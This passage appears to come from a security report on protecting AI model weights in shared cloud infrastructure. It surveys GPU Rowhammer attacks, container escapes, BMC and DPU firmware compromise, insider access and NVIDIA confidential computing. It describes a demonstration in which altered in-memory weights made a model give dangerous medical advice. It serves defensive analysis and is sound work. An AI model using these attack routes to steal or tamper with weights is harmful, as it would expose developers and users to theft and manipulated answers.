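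These attacks assume that customers share a GPU by taking turns or through MPS, typically in containers. Lin and colleagues don't know whether *GPUBreach* would work across MIG partitions or with confidential computing. The attack doesn't work on virtual GPUs without unified memory, which moves data automatically between the host and the GPU. According to Jin and colleagues, vGPU leaves this feature off by default.

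#### Error correction is no longer enough

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two. This stopped the earlier attacks because they caused so few flips. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a much more intensive method, which flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with at most 758 in earlier work. Some blocks had two or three flipped bits.

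Error correction can mistake three bit flips for a single error and make a wrong repair. Two flips trigger an alarm, but the GPU keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds before it stops them. *GPUThor* used this delay to take over a host whose IOMMU was off. With the IOMMU on, the attack needed a triple flip, and the researchers found only one across four sections of memory. The attack took four days to prepare, after which gaining access to memory took less than two minutes.

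With error correction enabled, Lin, Qu and colleagues took control on only one of the four cards, the A6000 in their own laboratory. The other three belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let customers enable error correction. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) gives the impression that the attack worked despite error correction on all four.

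They also carried out the takeover on a machine with no other users, where the layout of memory is easier to predict. Stealing a neighbour's weights with error correction on may therefore be harder than the results suggest, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a theft. Error correction is still worth using because it adds days of work for the attacker and produces warnings operators can watch for. But the count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and triple flips don't trigger the alarm.

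The Next Web reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026 and that the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November. Operators that still rent these cards to several customers at once should assume that others can now repeat the attack.

#### Does this affect data-centre GPUs?

All four vulnerable cards are NVIDIA workstation models from the Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. Some clouds rent them, but the leading developers' largest models run on GPUs with HBM. *GPUThor* produced no bit flips on the HBM cards that Lin, Qu and colleagues tested, or on those with GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA also says the method caused none on GDDR6X or HBM2e.

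This is good evidence that the published method doesn't work on HBM, but weaker evidence that no method will. Attack patterns have to suit each type of memory, and the A6000 seemed far less vulnerable before *GPUThor*. HBM2e is also older than the HBM3e in current racks. HBM3e has error correction built into its chips, though Lin, Qu and colleagues warn that several bit flips at once could still get past it. NVIDIA's earlier notice on Rowhammer listed Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that might be affected.

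Stronger defences would have to come from manufacturers. Memory chips can count how often a program accesses each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their data is corrupted. NVIDIA's driver could also keep page tables away from customers' data, so that an attacker cannot place data next to them. Until then, a tenant that must share a GPU is safer on one with HBM.

### Escaping from a container

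Many cloud services run customers' programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Containers start faster than VMs and waste less memory, but all containers on a host share its operating system. A flaw in that system, or in privileged software that sets up the containers, can give one customer control over every container on the host.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, had several such flaws. In September 2024, the security company Wiz disclosed one (CVE-2024-0132) that allowed a malicious container image, the package from which a container starts, to reach the host's files and then take over the host. The attacker only had to get the operator to run the image, and many GPU services routinely run images that customers supply. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2, but the fix was incomplete. It fixed the remaining flaw (CVE-2025-23359)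 in version 1.17.4, released in February 2025.

In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a separate flaw, CVE-2025-23266, that also gave a malicious container full control of the host. The container image needed only three lines of instructions. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of its Container Toolkit.

Wiz demonstrated the escapes but didn't report that anyone had used them to steal weights. They are probably a co-tenant's most practical route, because they don't depend on a particular kind of memory or require days of preparation or help from inside the victim's program. An attacker who controlled the host could search its memory for weight files and keys, or use a modified driver to copy the GPU's memory.

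The patches fix these flaws if the operator has installed them. Giving each customer its own VM also protects against similar undiscovered flaws, because an attacker who escapes a container reaches only the VM they already rent. To reach another customer, the attacker would also need a flaw in the hypervisor. A tenant that deploys containers on a managed service should therefore ask whether a VM separates it from other customers.

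### When a tenant rents whole servers

Most of these attacks require the attacker to run code on the same GPU or host as the victim. A tenant can keep other customers off both by renting whole servers, which the largest models generally need anyway.

| Risk from another customer | Shared GPU | Own GPUs in a shared server | Whole server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels through TLBs, caches and barriers | Yes | No | No |
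| Timing of traffic on the host | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bit flips in GPU memory | Yes, on vulnerable cards | No, unless the attacker takes over the host | No |
| Leftover data | During the rental and afterwards | After the rental | After the rental |
| Escape into the host | Yes | Yes | No |

Leftover data remains a concern because the operator will eventually rent the server to somebody else. NVIDIA's software normally clears GPU memory, but a crash could interrupt the clearing, and the next customer on a bare-metal server may control the driver. It is safest if the tenant overwrites the weights before giving up the machine and the operator resets the GPUs before anyone else can use them. Host memory and local disks may also hold copies of the weights, so it is safest to clear them too.

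A model provider that rents a whole server could still bring an attacker onto it by letting users run their own programs on a GPU, or by letting a model write and run programs there. *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* both worked from an ordinary program on a machine with no other customers. The container flaws pose the same problem if the provider runs users' containers beside its model. The provider can avoid these risks by running users' and models' code on separate servers that never hold weights.

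For developers of small models, a whole server may cost many times more than the share of a GPU they need. A single whole GPU attached to a VM is a reasonable compromise. It removes the leakage channels inside the GPU and stops other customers from flipping bits there. The main remaining risks are timing leaks on the host and a possible escape through the hypervisor. If that is too expensive, MIG on a recent GPU with HBM is a better choice than MPS or simple turn-taking on a workstation card, because published attacks across MIG partitions have revealed only limited information or needed a planted program to send the data.

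## Firmware, management systems and operator staff

Renting whole servers keeps other customers off the machine, but the operator's equipment and staff still have access to it. The hypervisor and firmware run below the tenant's operating system, while the baseboard management controller (BMC) and some network cards run alongside it. An attacker who takes over any of these gains the access the operator normally uses for maintenance.

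| Component | What it can reach without confidential computing | What the tenant can see |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | The VM's memory and the devices attached to it | Almost nothing |
| Host firmware | Any software that starts after it, including the hypervisor | On bare metal, usually a version number |
| BMC | Power, console, start-up settings and firmware, and the host through these | Sometimes a version number, but not who logs in |
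| GPU firmware | All of the GPU's memory | A version number |
| Network-card firmware | Traffic through the card and any memory the IOMMU lets it use | A version number, if the tenant manages the card |
| Data processing unit (DPU) | The same as a network card, or all of the host's memory if nothing restricts it | Very little, because the operator normally manages it |

Version numbers are weak evidence because the component usually reports its own, and altered firmware can report a false one.

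### The hypervisor

Operators routinely use the hypervisor's access to a VM's memory, for example to move a running VM to another host by copying its memory. The customer notices a short pause at most. VMs with whole GPUs attached usually can't be moved this way, but the hypervisor can still read their memory, and software inside the VM can't reliably detect the reads.

An outsider would need stolen administrator credentials or a flaw in the hypervisor. In March 2025, Broadcom fixed three flaws in VMware's hypervisors that attackers were already exploiting. Together, the flaws let someone with administrator rights in a VM take over the host. The largest clouds use other hypervisors for their ordinary VMs, so these flaws matter more to tenants of smaller operators.

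### Baseboard management controllers

A BMC doesn't hold weights, so an attacker who controls one has to use it to take over the host, for instance by installing altered firmware or starting the server with different software. This normally requires a restart, which stops the tenant's service. The attacker then gets the weights only if the tenant loads them again without noticing the change. Servers restart for many ordinary reasons, so a restart alone is weak evidence of an attack.

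The best-documented recent BMC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, lets an attacker bypass the login in MegaRAC, AMI software that many server makers build into their machines. AMI rated it 10 out of 10 for severity, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. The firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, according to its report *A Historic First*. Eclypsium's researchers had found it while examining the fix for a similar bug from 2023.

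AMI issued patches the same month. By then, more than 1,000 servers with MegaRAC exposed to the internet had been found, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*. In June, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, the first BMC flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for applying the vendor's fixes or abandoning the product. The listing is evidence that attackers target BMCs, but not that anyone has used one to steal weights, because CISA didn't describe the attacks.

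AMI's patch reaches a server only after the server's manufacturer has adapted it and the operator has installed it. A tenant usually can't tell whether this has happened.

More flaws of this kind are likely. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines.

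Operators connect their servers' BMCs to a management network, separate from the one customers use. Keeping this network off the internet blocks most outsiders, but someone who breaks into it or steals an administrator's login may be able to reach thousands of servers. The tenant can't monitor this network.

Control of a BMC can also extend to the hardware around the GPUs. In February 2025, NVIDIA fixed a flaw (CVE-2024-0114) in the controller that manages the eight-GPU board in Hopper servers. The flaw allowed an administrator of the server's BMC to gain administrator access to that controller. NVIDIA listed running code and disclosing information among the possible consequences.

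### GPUs, network cards and DPUs

GPU firmware runs on small processors inside the GPU that help manage its memory and start its programs. Malicious firmware could read all the weights. Because the GPU accepts only signed firmware, an attacker would need NVIDIA's signing key or a flaw in a signed version. Old versions with known flaws are still signed, so a tenant should check which version is running.

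A network card can read whatever memory the host shares with it. On AI servers this often includes GPU memory, because many tenants use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets the card read data directly from the GPU. Altered firmware on the card could copy anything in the shared memory. Sharing only small buffers limits how much it could copy, as with ordinary RDMA.

DPUs are network cards with their own processors, such as the BlueField cards in NVIDIA's racks. Operators can use them for security software as well as networking and storage. NVIDIA promotes their isolation from the host as a security benefit, because an attacker who controls the host can't switch off the monitoring on the card. NVIDIA's App Shield software inspects the state of the host or its VMs from the DPU, according to *NVIDIA Attestation*.

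App Shield helps an operator find malware, but it also means that reading a host's memory from a DPU is an intended use of the hardware. If the attacker is on the DPU, the isolation protects the attacker from the tenant's security software, which runs on the host and can't monitor the card.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

In October 2026, Eclypsium showed how an attacker in this position could change a model's answers. Eclypsium describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA and says such an attack could go undetected by traditional security tools (*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, 2026). CNN first reported the work (Lyngaas, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, 2026).

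*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker uses a server's DPU to read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The attacker needs access to the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off.

Eclypsium used this kind of access to alter a model's weights in memory. One change made the model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack can take less than a minute, and users see no sign of it (何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*).

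Checking the weight files beforehand doesn't prevent this. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium on an "integrity gap" between the files that passed the check and the weights that produce the answers. Eclypsium also suggested subtler uses, such as biasing a coding model towards insecure software. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker may therefore not need a DPU.

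#### How serious is it?

An outsider must first break into a DPU or BMC, which is difficult, but some of the operator's staff already have access to both. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The most obvious protection is an IOMMU, but on a rented VM the operator configures it and the tenant cannot directly check the settings. A bare-metal tenant can configure it from its own operating system, as long as the underlying firmware is sound.

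Eclypsium also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells firmware monitoring for AI servers, and in December 2025 it joined an NVIDIA programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA announced a new security platform at about the time of the demonstration. Kalaycı reports that two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible. Their review makes it reasonable to accept that the attack works under the stated conditions, but it doesn't establish how often real data centres meet them.

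#### Changing weights and copying them

The demonstration produced altered answers, not a stolen model. The two attacks need different things. Changing an answer may require only a small number of altered weights, while a thief has to find the whole model and send it out of the data centre. In principle a DPU is well placed to do this, because it has its own fast network connection. A BlueField-3 card can send 400 gigabits per second, so a terabyte would take at least

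$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{4 \times 10^{11} \text{ bits per second}} = 20 \text{ seconds}.$$

This assumes that the card can read all the weights at full speed and that nothing on the operator's network blocks or detects the transfer. Eclypsium's demonstration doesn't test either assumption, but it makes theft more plausible, because an attacker who can change code in the host's memory may be able to make the tenant's software reveal the weights or their key.

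Tampering and theft also leave different traces. A served model's weights never change, so a tenant can detect tampering by periodically comparing the copy in GPU memory with the original. This check is only as reliable as the host it runs on, but it is better than nothing. It can't detect theft, which doesn't alter the weights. Theft would show up mainly in outgoing traffic, but traffic from a DPU doesn't pass through the tenant's system.

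Theft can also lead to tampering. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that hackers with a stolen model can create vulnerabilities in it and bias its outputs. An attacker who wants a model to give a particular false answer has to work out which weights to change, which is much easier with a copy to practise on.

### Firmware that survives a change of customer

Firmware is stored in chips on the motherboard and on devices such as network cards, so erasing a server's disks doesn't affect it. If one customer alters the firmware, the next customer may receive an already compromised server.

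The risk is greatest on bare metal, where the customer controls the operating system and can communicate directly with much of the hardware. An attacker could exploit the MegaRAC flaw, for example, over the network or through the Redfish host interface, which connects the BMC to the server's own operating system. A bare-metal customer could therefore attack the BMC from inside the rented server, even if the operator had sealed off the management network. A customer on a VM would normally have to escape through the hypervisor first.

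In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated the problem in research it called Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM, made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC's firmware and added an extra user account. They returned the server, then rented the same one again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but not the altered firmware. IBM responded that it would reinstall the firmware on every BMC before passing a server to another customer.

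Cloudborne showed that a firmware change could survive a server's reassignment to another customer, but it didn't show that an attacker could use such a change to steal the later customer's data. Eclypsium has since argued that the same risk applies to AI clouds, which typically give a customer whole GPU servers and later reassign them. It also claims that a hidden backdoor in the BMC of an NVIDIA DGX server could give an attacker control of all the software on the machine, including language models. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and it hasn't shown such a backdoor being used to steal a model's weights.

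An attacker who left a backdoor in a rented server couldn't choose who rented it next. The backdoor would also need a way to send data out, and a BMC on a well-run management network can't contact the internet. But a leading developer rents so many servers that an attacker who tampered with a few dozen at the same operator might well reach that developer by chance.

The standard remedy is for the operator to reinstall or verify all firmware between customers, including firmware on the BMC, network cards, storage devices and GPU board. Eclypsium, discussing NIST's guidance, points out that operators of shared supercomputers may also need to validate firmware between users' jobs. Frequent checks take machines out of service, so operators have a financial reason to keep them short.

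### Operator staff

An insider can use many of these routes without exploiting a flaw. The risk comes from staff who work on the hypervisor, the firmware or the racks, and also from those who manage the identity system that controls access to them, since they may be able to give themselves or an accomplice more access.

Patching doesn't help against an insider, because the insider is using the system as designed. An outsider can get the same access by stealing an administrator's login, or by bribing or blackmailing its owner, so the threat doesn't require a disloyal employee.

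The people with access may also include contractors and staff in other countries. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" supervised them, but often lacked the technical knowledge to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft then said it would stop using China-based engineers for this work. ProPublica didn't report a theft, but the case suggests that human supervision can be weaker than it looks, even for a customer with unusually strict requirements.

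### What operators do

#### Hardware roots of trust

Large operators use a hardware root of trust, a small circuit with code and keys that an attacker can't easily change. When the server starts, this circuit checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the hypervisor. If a check fails, the server can stop booting or restore a good copy of the firmware. Google builds its own chip for this, called Titan. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have developed an open design called Caliptra.

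A root of trust makes it much harder for altered firmware to survive a restart. It doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in correctly signed firmware, or from changing memory after the server has started, as in Eclypsium's demonstration.

The firmware check can also fail. In September 2025, the security company Binarly disclosed two ways to make BMCs from Supermicro, a major maker of AI servers, accept altered firmware. One bypassed Supermicro's fix for an earlier flaw that NVIDIA's researchers had found. Binarly said the other also defeated the BMC's root of trust. The attacker needed administrator access to the BMC, which limits the danger from outsiders but not from insiders. Supermicro released fixes.

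#### Limits on staff access

Some operators restrict what their staff can do, commonly by granting access only for a specific task and a short time, often with a colleague's approval, and by logging every action. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox asks the customer to approve certain requests by support engineers, while Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log of staff access to their data. These services cover only the kinds of access that the operator has connected to them, which may not include a technician physically plugging a cable into a machine.

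AWS goes further. It says staff can't log in to the host on its Nitro servers and can manage it only through a limited set of logged commands, none of which can read a customer's memory. This is stronger than a rule against looking at customers' data, because an employee would have to change the system before misusing it. Some employees must still be able to write and approve updates to Nitro's software, so the protection depends on how many people have to agree to a change and how carefully they review it.

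#### Outside audits

AWS cites a 2023 review by the security consultancy NCC Group, which examined Nitro's architecture and found no gap in the design that would undermine AWS's claims about staff access. But a review of the architecture can't confirm that every server matches the design years later. AWS has also put a commitment on staff access into its service terms, so customers have a contractual claim if AWS breaks it.

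Most operators also commission regular audits, such as SOC 2, in which an accounting firm tests a sample of the operator's controls over several months. Customers can usually read the reports under a confidentiality agreement to find out whether an operator follows its own procedures, but the auditors don't normally look for flaws in firmware.

#### What a tenant can check

| Operator's claim | Evidence available to the tenant | What remains unknown |
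|---|---|---|
| Servers start only approved firmware | Signed evidence from the hardware, where the operator offers it | Whether the approved firmware has flaws |
| Staff can't read customers' memory | Design documents, outside reviews and contract terms | Whether a particular server follows the design |
| The operator approves and logs staff access | Audit reports, and logs if the operator shares them | Any access outside the logging system |
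| BMC firmware is up to date | Mostly the operator's word | Whether a reported version is genuine |
| The operator reinstalls firmware between customers | Audit reports and contract terms | Whether it did so on this server |

Only the first claim comes with evidence about the particular machine the tenant is using. The others depend on documents about the operator's general practice, and smaller or newer clouds may have fewer such documents.

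A tenant that spends billions of dollars can ask for more, such as the right to send its own auditors, test the firmware on randomly chosen servers and receive the logs of its BMCs. OpenAI's published measures for protecting advanced AI include tenant isolation, better physical security and audits designed for AI, so at least one large tenant has considered what to ask for. A small tenant generally has to accept the operator's standard terms, but it can choose an operator that publishes its design and offers signed evidence.

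## Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing blocks the hypervisor from accessing the tenant's VM and the GPU memory that holds the weights. This removes much of the technical access that the operator's staff would otherwise have. Audits and contracts set rules for staff but leave that access in place.

GPU-CC requires a CPU that can run confidential VMs, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The tenant's serving program runs without changes, but it can be much slower that way.

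### From a reset to loaded weights

Most of this account comes from the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues. An administrator turns on confidential computing mode with a setting that takes effect at the GPU's next reset. During the secure boot that follows, a small security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the chip, and starts the GSP only if the signature is valid. This firmware is bundled with the driver, so the tenant's own VM supplies it.

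The driver and the GSP then set up a shared secret using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and starting encrypted sessions. On an H100, this secret produces 44 session keys. Six protect communication with the GSP, six protect communication with a security engine called SEC2, and the other 32 are for the copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory.

A firewall also closes the host's normal routes to the GPU. PCIe devices have address windows that let the host read and write their control registers and memory. Gu and colleagues read an H100's entire 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time. Turning on GPU-CC cut the share of reads that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. NVIDIA doesn't document what those locations do, and Gu and colleagues have called on it to explain them.

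The firewall also blocks the host from accessing a protected region of GPU memory. This region can take up about 90% of the memory, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study.

To move the weights into the protected region, software in the VM then encrypts them piece by piece with a session key and places each piece in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the VM and the GPU can reach. The buffer is needed because devices can't access the VM's private memory. A copy engine fetches each piece, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into the protected region. The hypervisor can also read the staging buffer, but the weights there are encrypted. Resending an old piece fails because the encryption includes a counter that changes with every transfer.

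When the tenant gives up the GPU, SEC2 can reset it, deleting the keys and wiping the memory before the host regains access. This should prevent the next customer from finding leftover weights.

### Why HBM stays unencrypted

Because GPU-CC leaves HBM unencrypted, anyone who found a way around the firewall could copy the whole model.

The designers leave HBM unencrypted because it is hard to reach physically. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) explains that HBM connects to the processor through a thin piece of silicon called an interposer, and that the connections are so small that an attacker is unlikely to be able to tap them. Main memory is much easier to reach, so the CPU encrypts the part that belongs to a confidential VM.

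Yang and colleagues describe the safety of HBM as an assumption, which seems reasonable if the attacker is a technician with brief access to a rack. Stealing the GPU wouldn't help much, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. An attacker would have to open the package and probe it while the GPU was running. A well-equipped government laboratory might be able to do this, but probably not unnoticed inside a working data centre.

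This argument doesn't cover every GPU that offers the mode. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* includes the RTX PRO 6000 among them. That card's GDDR7 memory chips sit outside the GPU package, so their connections are easier to reach. A tenant considering the card should ask NVIDIA whether it protects that memory in some other way.

Yin and Wang agree with Gu and colleagues that only access control protects GPU memory in GPU-CC. Some descriptions wrongly say that this memory is encrypted. For example, Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they don't include GPU memory in their list of encrypted boundaries.

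### What Gu and colleagues tested

Gu and colleagues attached one GPU to a confidential VM on a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and to OpenSSL, the encryption library that NVIDIA's software uses. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious operator could. This let them examine six routes that data takes between the VM and the GPU.

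| Route | What GPU-CC protects | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Contents of each command | Queue positions and message headers |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Rough size of a transfer, from its timing |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents of each report | When an error occurs |
| Unified memory, which moves data automatically | The data and most commands | Some queue entries and completion signals |
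| Commands to wipe memory | Commands, against tampering only | The commands themselves and their completion signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's main software for running programs on GPUs | Probably weights and program code | Unknown |

None of the experiments recovered any weights. The most worrying result is that an attacker on the host could interfere with commands to the GSP. The attacker could use the unencrypted headers to follow what the driver was doing, and could change the queue positions to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues didn't demonstrate an attack that used this to access data.

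They later rated a similar weakness in unified memory as more serious. In the 2025 version, they treated tampering with its queue as a way to stop the service, which GPU-CC doesn't try to prevent. In the 2026 version, they also count it as a partial loss of integrity, meaning an attacker might influence what the GPU does.

CUDA is the biggest gap in the analysis because the weights pass through it and NVIDIA doesn't publish its code. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collecting the copy engines' keys and inferred that it must use them to encrypt weights, but they describe this as speculation.

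Two performance studies support their reasoning. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gibibytes (GiB) of data from a GPU and recorded 8.44 GiB passing through OpenSSL's decryption functions. Yin and Wang disabled the CPU's encryption instructions, and copying speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. Both results make it very likely that CUDA encrypts large transfers, but showing that it does so without mistakes would require a review of the closed code.

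Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team but don't name any resulting fixes. Older drivers reused another key for the commands that wipe memory. Newer drivers have separate keys for these commands, though one was still unused, and Gu and colleagues don't connect this change to their report.

In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that GPU-CC "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They recommend encrypting the queue information that remains unencrypted and making transfer times less revealing. Until NVIDIA makes these changes, a tenant should assume that the host can observe its pattern of activity.

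### Which attacks it stops

GPU-CC should block several of the most direct routes to the weights, judging by its design and the tests by Gu and colleagues. However, Gu and colleagues did not repeat the published attacks with GPU-CC turned on.

| Attack | Effect of GPU-CC |
|---|---|
| Reading the VM's memory from the hypervisor | The attacker gets encrypted data |
| Recording the PCIe link | The attacker gets encrypted data |
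| Copying GPU memory with a modified driver on the host | The firewall blocks the copy |
| Reading the VM's memory from a compromised DPU or network card | The device can reach only memory the VM has chosen to share |
| Recording traffic between racks | No effect; the tenant must encrypt the traffic |
| Breaking into the tenant's serving program | No effect |
| Stealing the key to the encrypted weight files from a key service | No effect |
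| Probing HBM inside the package | No effect |

The tenant has to trust NVIDIA and the CPU vendor but gains a lot in return. Without GPU-CC, an operator's administrators, or someone who has taken over their systems, could carry out all the attacks it blocks. However, the protection is only as strong as the confidential VM. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security problems in Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs, and many of those problems needed updates from the vendor.

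### The confidential inference whitepaper

Secure hardware is only part of a secure service. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a whitepaper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out principles for designing the rest. It considers three parties: the model's owner, the user who sends data to the model, and the service provider that runs the hardware. None of them should have to trust the others with its secrets.

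Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between protecting users' data and protecting the model. A service can do either without the other, because prompts and weights reach the GPU by different paths. To protect prompts, the user's device encrypts them so that only the program running the model can decrypt them. Ideally, the user can also check which program that is and confirm that it doesn't keep copies.

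To protect the model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose the same kind of key release as NVIDIA's guidance, in which only an approved program that passes attestation can decrypt the weights. The owner also needs to be sure that this program won't leak the weights, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to inspect its source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, which lets each party compile the code and confirm that the result matches the program in use.

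#### What the provider has to guarantee

The provider has to isolate the protected program in hardware so that even the hypervisor can't read its memory. It has to make sure attestation measures the software correctly and nobody steals the keys that sign the results. It may also supply a way to release decryption keys only to approved programs.

Limits on staff access are optional, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that any limits a provider offers also cover the administrative tools that can copy or reconfigure a service. They acknowledge that outsiders may find these limits hard to verify, and cite AWS's outside review as an example of how to check them.

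#### Where to keep the key

The easiest place to keep the decryption key is the cloud provider's key service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could then decrypt the weights. An attacker who took over the tenant's administrator account could also decrypt them after a simple change to the access rules.

Running the key service on the tenant's own machines removes the provider's access to the keys, but the tenant must then secure that service and check attestation evidence, which is easy to get wrong. The strictest option is to create the key inside the protected environment and never let it leave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the two highest security levels in a RAND report on protecting model weights effectively require this.

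Those levels also require protection against physical attacks. GPU-CC isn't designed to stop probing inside the chip package, so a tenant aiming for either level can't rely on it alone.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a program needs to decrypt the weights. This works well for serving models, because each copy needs the key only when it starts. But a busy service starts new copies often, so the key service might rarely be offline.

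The whitepaper doesn't cover the connections between accelerators, so a tenant with a large model needs separate protection for NVLink and RDMA. It also describes principles rather than a system that Anthropic uses to serve Claude.

### Performance costs

Yin and Wang found that GPU-CC hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. On a B300, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed. But when they served language models with vLLM, throughput fell by 13 to 27%.

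Most of the loss came from copies between the VM and the GPU. With GPU-CC on, one program could send data to the GPU at 11.3 gigabytes per second instead of 55.5. Each copy also had a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds, however small it was, and the program had to wait for the copy to finish. vLLM makes several small copies for every step of text generation. In one test, 1,138 of these copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost.

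The slowdown therefore depends on how busy the link is. When Yin and Wang sent requests at a fixed, low rate, throughput fell by only 1.1%. Restoring a saved key-value cache from host memory caused a much larger slowdown. In one test, the first token took 935 milliseconds to arrive instead of 405.

#### Recovering the lost speed

By default, vLLM prepares the next step while still copying out the results of the last one. This saves time on an ordinary GPU but wastes it under GPU-CC, because the copies can't overlap. Turning this feature off raised one model's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second.

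With the same setting and no GPU-CC, the model reached 4,153 tokens per second, so the remaining slowdown from GPU-CC was only about 1%. But the tenant still lost about 9% of the throughput of vLLM's default setting without GPU-CC, which reached 4,522 tokens per second.

Better software also made loading much faster. The standard loader took 287 seconds to put GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, into a B300's memory. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance and sending parts of the model through them in parallel.

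GPU-CC was on for both measurements, so the improvement says more about the loaders than about the cost of encryption. At 11.3 gigabytes per second, even a single channel could transfer the model's 59 GiB in under six seconds. For the trillion-parameter model split across four GPUs, each GPU's 250 GB would take

$$\frac{250 \text{ GB}}{11.3 \text{ GB/s}} \approx 22 \text{ seconds},$$

compared with 4.5 seconds without encryption. A service that runs for days would hardly notice the difference.

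#### Reconciling the figures

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is towards the favourable end of its own test results. It tested a 397-billion-parameter model on the same type of GPU as Yin and Wang, but used SGLang, another serving program, with changes for GPU-CC. One change moves the copying of generated tokens off the program's critical path. Across 14 combinations of workload and prompt length, throughput was 1.0 to 7.5% lower, averaging just under 4%.

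Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found losses of 1 to 3% on B200 GPUs with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with standard software. They trace much of the difference to kernel launches, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer under GPU-CC. The CUDA graphs feature can combine many launches into one. In their simplified model of text generation, GPU-CC made each step 2.41 times as long without CUDA graphs and 1.04 times with them.

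In tests, encrypting NVLink also added overhead that grew with the traffic between GPUs. For one large model, the overhead was about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. A tenant can therefore reduce this overhead by running each copy of the model on no more GPUs than it needs.

Jain and colleagues give a latency overhead of 10 to 20%, which they take from other studies. This isn't directly comparable with figures for throughput, because latency is the time a user waits, while throughput is the total amount of text a service produces in a given time.

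| Source | Test | Cost of GPU-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | Matrix multiplication on B300 | 0.2% |
| Yin and Wang | vLLM with default settings on B300 | 13–27% of throughput |
| NVIDIA | SGLang with changes for GPU-CC on B300 | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Well-configured software on B200 | 1–3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Standard software on B200 | 30–40% of throughput |
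| Jain and colleagues | Earlier studies | 10–20% of latency |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the software. A tenant that adapts its serving program should probably plan to lose a few percent, while one that only turns on GPU-CC could lose a quarter or more. The three groups that took these measurements all sell confidential computing or the hardware for it, and Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once. Independent measurements would be useful, especially for models spread across more than eight GPUs.

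### Direct trusted links between devices

Much of the remaining performance overhead comes from the staging buffer. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA plan to remove it with Trusted I/O, which would let an approved GPU read a confidential VM's private memory directly.

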